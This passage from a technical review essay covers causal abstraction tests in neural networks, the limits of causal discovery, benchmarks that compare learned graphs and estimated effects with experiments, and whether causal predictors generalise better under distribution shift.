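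Xia and Bareinboim then allow the modeller to merge values within a cluster, which raises the cholesterol problem again. Their nutrition example groups carbohydrate, fat and protein into a cluster and summarises it by calories, calculated as 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein, with each nutrient in grams. A dish with 90 g of carbohydrate and one with 40 g of fat both have 360 calories. Treating them as the same value is safe only if they have the same effect on BMI.

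We can use the definitions of abstraction to check whether one given model abstracts another, but a researcher usually has neither. Xia and Bareinboim therefore train a neural causal model directly on the coarse variables, with the cluster graph built in. They can then use it to test whether an effect is identifiable and to estimate it. In a variant for images, the network also learns how to represent the values of each cluster.

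In one of their illustrations, they combine consumer spending, investment, government spending, imports and exports into gross domestic product to estimate its effect on average income. Janzing and Garrido Mejia use a very similar quantity, gross national product, as an example of a variable without well-defined interventions, because a government could raise it in many ways. Training a network on the coarse variable does not settle this disagreement, because we would still have to find out whether a rise in exports and an equal rise in government spending have the same effect on income.

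### Testing abstractions inside neural networks

Researchers can read and set every unit in a neural network, whereas nobody can set every variable in an economy or a human body. This access lets researchers test directly whether a network is carrying out a particular algorithm, by treating the network as the detailed model and the algorithm as the coarse one.

Take an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers. It adds the ones digits, carries 1 if their sum is more than 9, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. To test whether some group of units holds the carry, researchers use an *interchange intervention*:

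1. Run the network on 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, and record the activity of those units.
2. Run the network on 27 + 64, where the algorithm carries 1, but replace the activity of those units with the recorded values.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's. Without the carry, the algorithm gives 81 instead of 91.

The share of number pairs for which the two outputs agree measures how closely the algorithm abstracts the network.

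A variable is often spread across several units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Two of its units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). These values are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so the two units together show whether the first pair matches, but neither is enough alone.

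In trained networks, a variable may correspond to a combination of units, such as the sum of two. An interchange intervention then replaces the sum with its value on another input and keeps the difference. For example, if the units are at 3 and 1 on the original input and at 0 and 2 on the other, the sum changes from 4 to 2 and the difference stays at 2, so the new values are 2 and 0. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and other co-authors published in 2024, looks for such combinations by learning a rotation of a layer's activity. It found the pair-comparison algorithm in a trained network where no grouping of individual units had matched the algorithm.

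### Matching any algorithm to any network

Rotations are a narrow class of functions, and some networks seem to store information in more complicated ways. Sutter and colleagues proved that if we allow every invertible function of a layer's activity, including nonlinear ones, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network. The theorem covers interventions whose values come from real inputs, as in the carry example, and it assumes that:

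- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as finite strings of text do.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result holds because each layer's activity completely identifies the input. A complicated enough function can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and return the activity that produces the required output. The function then performs the computation that the test was supposed to find in the network.

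Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They used a task in which a language model completes a sentence with the right name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, the missing name is Juana. With nonlinear functions, they matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With linear functions, they came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

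The theorem doesn't cover new inputs, and Sutter and colleagues found that a learned match failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this. They accept that even a contrived match gives a researcher control over the network, and are willing to call it an implementation of the algorithm. But they think it explains the network's behaviour only if it helps predict what the network will do with new inputs. They cite work in which variables found with linear functions helped predict behaviour on variants of a task.

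The theorem does not apply if only linear functions are allowed, but some false matches are still possible. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a test can appear to confirm that the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural. In a simplified version, one direction in the network's activity, g, records gender (−1 for a man, 1 for a woman) and has no effect on the verb. Another direction, n, controls the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. All the subjects are singular, so n = −1.

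We can describe the same activity by g and b, where b = n − g. For a sentence about a man, g = −1 and b = 0. If we copy g = 1 from a sentence about a woman and keep b fixed, n = b + g changes from −1 to 1, and the network produces "are" instead of "is". Gender appears to affect the verb only because we held b fixed instead of n, just as the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which part we hold fixed.

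The 2026 paper proves that a linear function can create such a match whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Its experiments found a match for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The researchers learned two coordinates of the model's activity. Replacing the first and keeping the second changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. But when they removed both coordinates, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relies on them, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. An output of 81 in the interchange test is therefore not enough to show that a network uses a carry.

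### Deciding in advance what counts as an intervention

Ordinary causal models allow a freedom similar to the choice of a matching function, because researchers can choose which actions count as interventions on a variable. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) point out that a model predicts the results of interventions, whereas people perform actions. Suppose a researcher claims that raising total cholesterol always raises the risk of heart disease, but a diet raises total cholesterol and the risk falls. The researcher can reply that the diet was not an intervention on total cholesterol alone, because it must also have affected the risk in some other way. If the researcher gives this reply whenever a prediction fails, no experiment can refute the claim.

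Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable rules for interpreting actions lead to exactly this situation:

- If an action produces the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action cannot count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions we are considering.
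- An action does not count as an intervention if it creates dependences that the graph rules out.

Suppose an action counts as intervention d, but its results differ from the model's prediction for d. The results still fit the graph, so the model predicts exactly these results for some other intervention e, which may change every mechanism in the model. We can add e to the interventions under consideration without affecting the status of d. The action then counts as e, because it produces the results predicted for e. It cannot also count as d, because the predictions for d and e differ. Under these rules, an action that changes the data counts as an intervention only if the model predicted its results correctly, so every model that fits the observational data passes every test.

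We have to give up at least one of the rules to make a causal claim testable. For example, we could accept only interventions that cut a variable off completely from its usual causes, even if a partial change would explain the results. Experiments could then refute a model, but if an action cuts off one variable and only partly changes another, the results might also count against a good model.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that researchers in successful sciences often settle this question through experimental protocols and background knowledge. A trial protocol that names a drug and a dose before anyone sees the results leaves little room to reinterpret a failure. If two actions named in a protocol both bring total cholesterol to 200 but lead to different risks, the researcher has to replace total cholesterol with LDL and HDL or restrict the claim to one of the actions. For a neural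 network, the researcher can similarly choose the class of matching functions beforehand, then test the match both on new inputs and by removing the directions it relies on.

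## Whether learned graphs and estimated effects agree with experiments

Feedback and badly defined variables are reasons to expect causal methods to fail on some systems. To find out how often these methods fail, researchers compare learned graphs with graphs known from experiments, engineering or expert opinion, and compare effects estimated from records with the results of randomised trials.

### Near-cancellations in finite samples

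Theory predicts some of the errors in learned graphs, because near-cancellations, which faithfulness allows, can look exact in a finite sample.

Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, give an example in which X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes, Y is a later measure of disease and Z is a hidden common cause. All three have variance 1:

X := aZ + N_X

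Y := bX + cZ + N_Y

The correlation between X and Y is b + ac. If a = 0.9, c = −0.8 and b = 0.72, the correlation is zero, even though smoking strongly affects disease. Faithfulness rules out this case but allows b = 0.73, which gives a correlation of 0.01. Detecting a correlation this small with 80% probability takes about 78,000 people. With 10,000, a test would usually miss it, and a discovery method would wrongly conclude that smoking does not cause disease. For any sample size, some value of b closer to 0.72 would make the correlation too small for the test to detect reliably.

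Robins and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. A method is *pointwise consistent* if, for any given system, its probability of error shrinks to zero as the data grow. PC has this property under its assumptions. A method is *uniformly consistent* if some sample size keeps the probability of error below a chosen limit for every system the assumptions allow. No method is uniformly consistent under the Markov condition and faithfulness alone when common causes may be hidden. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the $k$-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) notes that this is also true without hidden common causes if the time order is unknown. The result applies to independence tests, scores and Bayesian methods, so nobody can say in advance how much data is enough.

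*Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang, 2012) showed that a stronger assumption, called *strong faithfulness*, restores the guarantee. It requires every correlation that the graph does not force to be zero, including correlations given other variables, to be larger than some threshold λ. For PC, λ can be roughly 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 samples and 0.01 for 10,000.

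Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, calculated how often random models violate strong faithfulness. Their models are linear with Gaussian noise, and they draw the strength of each arrow uniformly between −1 and 1. The share of violations is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^k, where k depends on the graph. With ten variables, this gives:

| Graph | k | Violations at λ = 0.1 | Violations at λ = 0.01 |
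| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree, with no closed loops even if we ignore the arrowheads | 9 | at least 61% | at least 9% |
| Ring, with one closed loop if we ignore the arrowheads | 46 | at least 99% | at least 37% |
| One cause that affects one outcome through eight intermediate variables | 1,032 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

PC requires only some of these correlations to be large. Counting only those lowers the bounds for the ring to 95% and 25% and leaves the other bounds unchanged.

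These figures overstate the problem, because a single correlation below the threshold counts as a violation, and PC may still get most of the graph right. In a tree, violations come only from weak arrows, which an ordinary regression could also miss. In the other two graphs, they also come from near-cancellations between different paths. The results also depend on the range of arrow strengths, since stronger arrows would make violations rarer.

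If the researcher knows the time order of the variables and no common causes are hidden, they only have to test whether each possible arrow has zero strength, and cancellations no longer matter. Experiments can also remove a cancellation. In the smoking example, randomly assigning X breaks its link with Z and leaves only the effect b. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) builds on this idea by using interventions alone. But randomising X does not reveal two causal routes from X to Y that cancel each other, unless the experimenter also blocks one of them.

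### How to score a learned graph

Suppose the true graph is the earlier one with the arrows A → C, B → C and C → D, and a method returns A → C, C → B, C → D and A → D. Two of its four arrows are correct, so its *precision* is 0.5. It has found two of the three true arrows, so its *recall* is 0.67. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

A perfect graph scores 1, and a graph with no correct arrows scores 0.

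The *structural Hamming distance* (SHD) counts the arrows we would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one. Here it is 2, because we have to reverse C → B and delete A → D. Graphs with the same SHD can have different F1 scores. For example, an empty graph and a graph with all three true arrows and three false ones both have an SHD of 3, but their F1 scores are 0 and 0.67. SHD also tends to grow with the size of the graph, so it is a poor way to compare results across systems of different sizes.

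### Simulations that give away the answer

Researchers mostly test discovery methods on simulated data, where they know the true graph. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that common simulators accidentally reveal much of that graph through the variances. If B := wA + N_B, then

Var(B) = w² · Var(A) + Var(N_B)

so B always has more variance than A if w is above 1 or below −1. Simulators often draw w between 0.5 and 2 or between −2 and −0.5, and two thirds of these values meet the condition. Many of the others also give B more variance because of its noise, and the variance tends to build up along a chain of arrows.

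Varsortability is the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with less variance to one with more. It is 0.5 if the variances contain no information about the causal order. Its average was above 0.94 in the linear simulations that Reisach and colleagues ran and above 0.71 in common nonlinear simulations.

Sortnregress is a deliberately simple method written to test how much this matters. It sorts the variables by variance, predicts each one from those before it and drops the weak predictors. On graphs with 10 to 50 variables, it did about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, another method based on continuous optimisation. With all variables rescaled to variance 1, sortnregress could only guess the order, and NOTEARS also did far worse. One version of GOLEM improved, but it still recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class. PC does not use the variances, so rescaling does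 not affect it.

Real data may not follow this pattern. A darts player's distance from the board affects how far the darts land from the target, but the distance from the target may vary much less than the distance from the board. Using the standard expert graph, Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of only 0.57 in the protein data that Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005.

Simulated data can still reveal causal direction after rescaling. In the chain X₁ := N₁, X₂ := X₁ + N₂, X₃ := X₂ + N₃, where all the noise terms have variance 1, the correlation is 0.71 between X₁ and X₂ and 0.82 between X₂ and X₃, whatever the units. Because correlations tend to grow along the arrows in such simulations, a program can guess the direction of a chain with better than 50% accuracy, although the chain and its reverse are Markov equivalent. A high score on rescaled data may therefore reflect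 how the data were simulated.

### From simulations to real tables

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared 18 methods on 1,200 SCMs. A program generated 1,000 of these with many kinds of graph, function and noise. Another 100 describe practical processes, such as how people protect themselves from wildfire smoke, and 100 use scientific formulas, such as the one that converts air pressure at a weather station to pressure at sea level. The comparison also includes 13 real tables with published graphs. These are the F1 scores of three pretrained models that received only observational data:

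| Model | Generated SCMs | Practical processes | Scientific formulas | Real tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

FoundCause leads in all three kinds of simulation and comes last of the three on real tables. Many older methods did poorly even in simulations. A control that puts the variables in random order and then runs regressions scored between 0.20 and 0.28, against 0.18 to 0.28 for NOTEARS and 0.22 to 0.33 for PC. (Scoring directed arrows puts PC at a disadvantage, since it deliberately leaves some lines undirected.)

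On SCMs with 30 variables, FoundCause scored 0.43 with 100 rows, 0.64 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 10,000. Most methods improved little beyond 2,000 rows, and two pretrained models got worse. The remaining errors therefore seem to come mainly from the methods' assumptions and training, or from limits on what can be learned from observational data, rather than from too little data.

One possible reason for the fall in FoundCause's score is that its training data resemble the simulations more than the real tables. Another is that the published graphs, which nobody has independently verified, may be wrong. But CDFM reached 0.39 on the same tables, so faulty graphs alone probably don't explain FoundCause's low score. The averages are also uncertain because scores vary widely between tables. On the seven tables that include experiments, TabCausal did best, with an F1 of 0.46 when it could use the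 experimental data.

### Where the true graph comes from

A published graph can rest on anything from an engineer's design to an expert's opinion, and this affects what a low score means.

| Data | Basis for the correct answer | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal Chambers | The design of a device, and experiments on it | The systems are much simpler than a cell or an economy |
| CausalBench | Measured effects of suppressing genes | Direct and indirect effects look alike |
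| Sachs protein data | Biologists' knowledge of the signalling pathways | The graph may be wrong for the cells in the study |
| CauFin | Three annotators' judgement of accounting mechanisms | No experiment confirms the arrows |

The Causal Chambers are a computer-controlled wind tunnel and light tunnel. In the wind tunnel, for example, the computer sets the fan speed and sensors record the air pressure. The builders know which parts affect which, and can check the arrow from fan speed to air pressure by changing the fan speed at random. If a method fails here, the method is probably at fault. Success shows that it can handle real sensors and real noise, but not that it can handle the many hidden causes in a living cell.

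The Sachs data contain measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in thousands of human immune cells, some of them treated with chemicals that stimulate or block particular molecules. Researchers usually score a learned graph against a network that biologists assembled from many earlier studies. However, *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* reports that causal connections between signalling proteins depend on biological context. A learned arrow counted as an error may therefore be real in these cells, and the standard network may include arrows that are absent from them.

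### Suppressing genes one at a time

Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022), in *CausalBench*, avoided the need for an expert graph by scoring methods on experimental results. They used two data sets of about 163,000 cells each, one from a line of leukaemia cells and the other from a line of retinal cells. In most of these cells, experimenters had suppressed a single gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The experiments covered 622 genes in the leukaemia cells and 383 in the retinal cells. The benchmark holds back a fifth of the cells to test the predicted arrows with two measures:

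- The **mean Wasserstein distance** is the average strength of the effects behind the predicted arrows. For an arrow from gene A to gene B, it measures how far the distribution of B's activity shifts when somebody suppresses A. Higher is better.
- The **false omission rate** covers pairs of genes that no path of predicted arrows connects. It is the share of these pairs in which suppressing the first gene does change the second. Lower is better.

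In simulations, methods that use interventional data usually beat methods that use only observational data. On these cells they did no better, and methods based on causal theory did no better than methods without it. Some methods also could not handle so many genes.

The organisers then held a contest to improve on this. Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023), in *The CausalBench challenge*, report these results for the leukaemia cells, among others:

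| Method | Mean Wasserstein distance | False omission rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MeanDifference, 1,000 strongest pairs | 0.590 | 0.170 |
| MeanDifference, 5,000 strongest pairs | 0.442 | 0.143 |
| SparseRC | 0.357 | 0.165 |
| DCDI-G | 0.183 | 0.182 |
| GIES | 0.155 | 0.183 |

GIES, which extends GES to interventions, and DCDI-G, which uses continuous optimisation, both existed before the contest. SparseRC, a new entry, learns a linear DAG and assumes that only a few genes start the changes seen in each cell. MeanDifference, a far simpler method, compares the second gene's average activity in each pair with and without suppression of the first, and returns the pairs with the largest differences.

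MeanDifference has an advantage in the scoring because it directly measures the kind of effect that increases the Wasserstein distance. If A affects C only through B, an arrow from A to C still earns a good score. MeanDifference also cannot estimate the effects of genes that nobody has suppressed. With only a quarter of the interventions, SparseRC scored nearly as well as MeanDifference on the leukaemia cells and tied for second place on the retinal cells. The contest produced methods that make good use of experiments, but it did not test whether they can separate direct effects from indirect ones.

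Another way to deal with missing experiments is to predict their results. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* used a trained model to predict the effects of suppressing genes that nobody had suppressed. These predictions lowered the false omission rate of the best methods from the contest.

Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested methods on simulated data and on real cells. They scored the simulations with a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. With ten simulated genes and no measurement noise, AVICI scored 0.92, DCDI 0.90 and the difference in means 0.80. AVICI and DCDI needed thousands of cells to reach these scores, and both did much worse with realistic measurement noise. With 40 genes and noise, the difference in means scored highest.

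The real data came from melanoma cells in which experimenters had targeted genes with CRISPR. Sprengel and Velten measured the agreement between two learned graphs as the number of arrows they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For graphs of all 221 genes that passed quality control, the highest agreement between any two methods was 4.8%. Two graphs that differ this much cannot both be close to the true graph, which is unknown.

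### Decisions by companies

Business data have no equivalent of the single-gene experiments available in biology. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, followed 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters. Their benchmark, CauFin, covers which of 71 types of corporate action directly affect which of 11 items in a company's accounts, such as revenue or equity. Three annotators, who did not see the data, labelled 222 action-item pairs as direct and 429 as not direct.

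A method gives every pair a score. The researchers calculated how often a direct target of an action scores higher than an indirect target of the same action. Random guessing gives 0.5. This measure is flawed because some items are direct targets of many actions, so the last column ranks each score against the other scores for the same item.

| Method | Original score | Score after ranking within items |
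| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between action and later change, one pair at a time | 0.824 | 0.643 |
| LiNGAM, adapted to repeated measurements | 0.700 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+, a version of PC for time series | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Granger test, which asks whether an action helps predict the item | 0.620 | 0.579 |
| DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series | 0.528 | 0.501 |
| Share of other actions labelled direct for the same item, using no company data | 0.860 | 0.5 |

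No discovery method beat simple correlation on either measure, although correlation's lead over the Granger test in the last column is within the margin of error. The researchers chose each method's settings using the expert labels, so these scores are more likely to be too high than too low. PCMCI+ is an exception because it was too slow to tune fully.

Jonnalagedda and colleagues traced part of the failure to measurable features of the data:

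- **Rare actions.** To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, their basic test needs about 752 occurrences of an action. Forty of the 71 actions occur less often than that, and they account for 132 of the 222 direct pairs.
- **Heavy tails.** Even after the researchers capped extreme values, the top 1% of rows contributed between 27% and 76% of each item's sum of squares. Fewer than a thousand rows can therefore dominate a regression on nearly 90,000.
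- **Persistence.** Five of the 11 items are hard to distinguish from random walks, so they can produce misleading correlations like the one between Venetian sea levels and British bread prices.
- **Simultaneous actions.** For the typical action, 89% of occurrences fall in a quarter when the same company also took another action. If two actions always occur together, no method can separate their effects.

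They also gave a regression the expert graph's direct causes for each item, so it did not have to discover which variables to hold fixed. If the graph is correct and complete, this should remove the associations for pairs that are not direct. But for items such as revenue and cash flow, the score fell from 0.647 to 0.533, and most of the associations that should have disappeared remained. The graph may omit some causes, or the regression may be too crude. The annotators agreed unanimously on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs, so these results are better evidence that the data are difficult than that any particular method is wrong.

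### Estimated effects and randomised trials

Estimating a single effect is easier than learning a whole graph, and a randomised trial can provide the right answer for comparison. The economist Robert LaLonde made a well-known comparison of this kind in 1986. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme had given temporary jobs to randomly chosen disadvantaged workers in the United States. Among men, it raised 1978 earnings by $886 on average. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with men from two national surveys. Without adjustment, the programme appeared to reduce earnings by $15,578 with one survey and by $8,870 with the other, because the men in the surveys were already much better off. The statistical adjustments common at the time gave widely varying answers, and nobody could have told from the surveys alone which to believe.

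Imbens and Yiqing Xu reanalysed the data in 2024. When they compared only people with similar characteristics, modern methods gave similar estimates. But in a placebo test, the same methods also found effects on earnings in 1975, before the programme could have had any. Agreement between methods therefore does not prove that adjusting for the recorded characteristics removes all confounding. A placebo test can reveal remaining confounding without a trial.

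Medical records have given more encouraging results. For the RCT-DUPLICATE project, Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues tried to reproduce 32 drug trials with US insurance claims. They wrote a protocol for each study in advance, selected patients who resembled those in the trial, and matched users of the drug with similar patients on the alternative treatment. In 2023 they reported a correlation of 0.82 between their estimates and the trial results. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16, although they had not planned this split in advance. Even without confounding, the two studies can disagree because they measure different effects, for example when patients in ordinary care take a drug for less time than patients in a trial.

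Advertising is a much harder case. Brett Gordon, Florian Zettelmeyer and colleagues compared 15 Facebook advertising experiments with observational estimates in 2019, and often found large errors. In 2023 Gordon, Robert Moakler and Zettelmeyer extended the comparison to 663 experiments. In each experiment, Facebook had withheld the adverts from a random group of users. The researchers tried to recover the effect by comparing users who saw an advert with users who did not, adjusting for more than 5,000 characteristics. The table gives the median percentage increase that each approach attributed to the adverts:

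| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying it | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning uses flexible models to predict both who sees the advert and who responds. Matching compares users with a similar predicted chance of seeing it. Both methods overestimated the effects several times over. Facebook's system shows adverts to people who seem likely to respond, and even thousands of recorded characteristics did not include everything that influenced who saw them.

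The adjustment formula is correct in all of these cases if its assumptions hold. The cases differ in whether the available records show why some people got the treatment. A researcher can include an unrecorded reason in the graph, but the data on it will still be missing.

### How health researchers report their graphs

None of these comparisons tests whether drawing a DAG leads to better estimates, and published studies often report too little for anyone to judge. In a 2021 review, Peter Tennant and colleagues examined 234 health research articles that used DAGs to choose variables for adjustment. Only 62% of the articles made at least one DAG available, 48% reported which variables needed adjustment according to the DAG, and 21% stated the exact effect to be estimated.

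The available DAGs had 12 variables and 29 arrows on average. An acyclic graph with 12 variables can have up to 66 arrows, so a graph of this size rules out 37 direct effects. Readers cannot question these assumptions unless the article shows the graph. The survey therefore weakens the argument that DAGs make assumptions visible, at least as researchers used them at the time. Better reporting could make the assumptions visible.

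### What a decisive benchmark would need

A stronger test of causal discovery would score each method's predictions about new experiments as well as the arrows in its graph. Its organisers would need a real system in which they can set many variables, alone and in combination, such as cells in which they can suppress two genes at once. They would run each method on observational data and the results of some experiments, then use it to predict the results of the rest.

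Experiments that change several variables at once would show whether a method can separate direct from indirect effects. If A affects C only through B, changing A has no effect on C while B is held fixed. This prediction follows from a correct causal graph, but MeanDifference cannot make it from experiments on single genes. The organisers should also hide the names and units of the variables, so that methods cannot rely on memory or on variances, and include predictive models without a graph for comparison. They would have to repeat the test on several kinds of system, including some with feedback, because a method that works on cells may not work on companies.

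To test estimated effects, researchers could randomly divide volunteers into two groups, assign treatments at random in one, and let people in the other choose their own. Teams of analysts would estimate the treatment's effect using only the data on people who chose, before seeing the randomised group's results. Both groups would come from the same population, with the same treatments and measurements, so a consistent gap between the estimates and the trial would point to faulty adjustment much more clearly than in the earlier comparisons. If the researchers also decided at random which teams had to draw a DAG first, they could measure whether drawing one makes the estimates more accurate.

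## Whether causal structure makes predictions hold when conditions change

Schölkopf and others expect causal mechanisms to stay fixed when other parts of a distribution change. If they are right, a model that predicts a target only from its causes should usually lose less accuracy in a new environment than a model that uses everything correlated with the target. This claim is easier to test than an estimated causal effect, because researchers only have to compare predictions with outcomes in the new environment.

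### When it pays to use only the causes

Let X₁ be a risk factor, Y the severity of a disease and X₂ a test result, with

X₁ := N₁, Y := X₁ + N_Y, X₂ := cY + N₂

where the noise terms are independent with variance 1, and c = 1 in training. As in the earlier example of invariant causal prediction, the best prediction from both inputs is 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, with an average squared error of 0.5, against 1 for the cause alone. Now suppose that another laboratory runs the test and c changes. The error of the model with both inputs becomes 0.5c² − 1.5c + 1.5:

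| Link from disease to test result | Error with both inputs | Error with the cause alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged (c = 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half as strong (c = 0.5) | 0.875 | 1 |
| Absent (c = 0) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Reversed (c = −1) | 3.5 | 1 |

The cause-only model has the same error in all of these environments, but it is more accurate than the model with both inputs only if c falls below about 0.38 or rises above 2.62. A shift can also make the model with both inputs more accurate, since its error falls to 0.375 if c rises to 1.5. If c can take any value, the error of every linear model that uses X₂ has no upper limit, so the cause-only model has the lowest worst-case error.

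The general result has the same form. It assumes that the model includes every direct cause of the target and that the new environment changes the inputs but not the target's mechanism. The theorem that robust agents learn causal models is also about agents that cope with every shift, including extreme ones.

So there are two predictions to test. The cause-only model should be about as accurate after any shift of this kind as before it, but it should beat a model with all inputs only after strong shifts. (In classification, even a causal model can lose some accuracy if the new environment has more borderline cases.)

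### When invariant risk minimisation fails

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that predict the target in the same way in every training environment, but these features may not be causal. In 2021 Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed that, in their linear model, the method needs more training environments than there are spurious features.

An example with cows and camels shows why. Suppose a program measures the greenness and shade of each photo's background. These are the averages for cows, and camels have the opposite values:

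| Environment | Greenness | Shade | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First training set | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Second training set | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| New photos | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

If the noise is the same everywhere, the sum predicts the animal equally well in both training sets. Invariant risk minimisation therefore accepts the sum, even though it predicts the wrong animal in the new photos. A third training set with a different sum would expose the problem, but real photos have far more background features than researchers have training sets.

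Rosenfeld et al. proved that, with nonlinear features, a model can almost perfectly satisfy the IRMv1 penalty in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained model in environments that differ enough from the training environments.

The choice of environments matters as well as their number. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) used handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label, with the link reversed in one environment, where standard algorithms did badly. Adding an environment with a weaker link in the usual direction did not fix this, but adding one with a reversed link brought the worst accuracy much closer to the rest.

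### Image benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) was the first large comparison, covering nine algorithms on seven image collections, each with several environments. The results were discouraging for all specialised methods because empirical risk minimisation, which pools all the training data and minimises the average error, matched the best published results when implemented carefully.

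Later figures for single benchmarks fit this pattern. For a benchmark with four environments (art, clip art, product pictures and real photos), *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists an average accuracy of 60.6% for empirical risk minimisation, 58.0% for invariant risk minimisation and 62.4% for CORAL, a method without a causal model.

The results of repeating these tests with today's models would be hard to interpret. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that training data collected from the whole web may already contain the styles that are meant to be new to the model.

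### Sixteen tasks on real tables

Image benchmarks compare algorithms, but they cannot directly compare causes with other inputs, because nobody has labelled which parts of a photo are causes. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), made this comparison on 16 tables about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used published research to sort the inputs for each task. For diabetes, for example:

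- The **causal** inputs are sex, education, marital status and former smoking.
- The **arguably causal** inputs also include obesity, diet and others that diabetes may itself affect.
- The **anti-causal** inputs, such as high blood pressure, are probably effects of diabetes.

They trained about 42,000 models and tested them in new environments. For the diabetes task, the new environment was people of a different race. On all 16 tasks, models that used all inputs had the highest accuracy, or matched it within the margin of error, in both the old and new environments. On seven tasks, these models also lost significantly less accuracy in the new environment than causal models did. Causal models lost less on only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

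Adding anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment on all five tasks with anti-causal inputs. Invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs. The PC algorithm reported causes of the target on only four of 14 tasks, and one cause it reported for unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked that year.

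Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, found the same pattern on eight tables, using Nastl and Hardt's groups of inputs. These are the average results for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees:

| Inputs | Accuracy in familiar environments | Accuracy in new environments | Loss (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
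| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

Invariant risk minimisation with all inputs lost only 6.3 points, but was just 64.9% accurate in new environments. These averages come from five random settings of each method, so better tuning might have improved its results.

### Mild shifts, wrong causes and too few environments

Defenders of causal methods have several replies, one of which is that the shifts were too mild. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that popular benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. In these benchmarks, models that are more accurate in familiar environments are usually also more accurate in new ones, which would be surprising if their extra accuracy came from correlations that reverse there.

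Averages can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found groups of similar test examples in which this pattern does not hold. However, their program searches for such groups, and ordinary models failing on them does not show that a causal model would do better.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined three of Nastl and Hardt's datasets where causal inputs had performed especially badly. Many non-causal inputs had almost the same relationship to the target in both environments, so excluding them had little benefit. In a simulation where this relationship changed sign, the model that used only causal inputs performed best.

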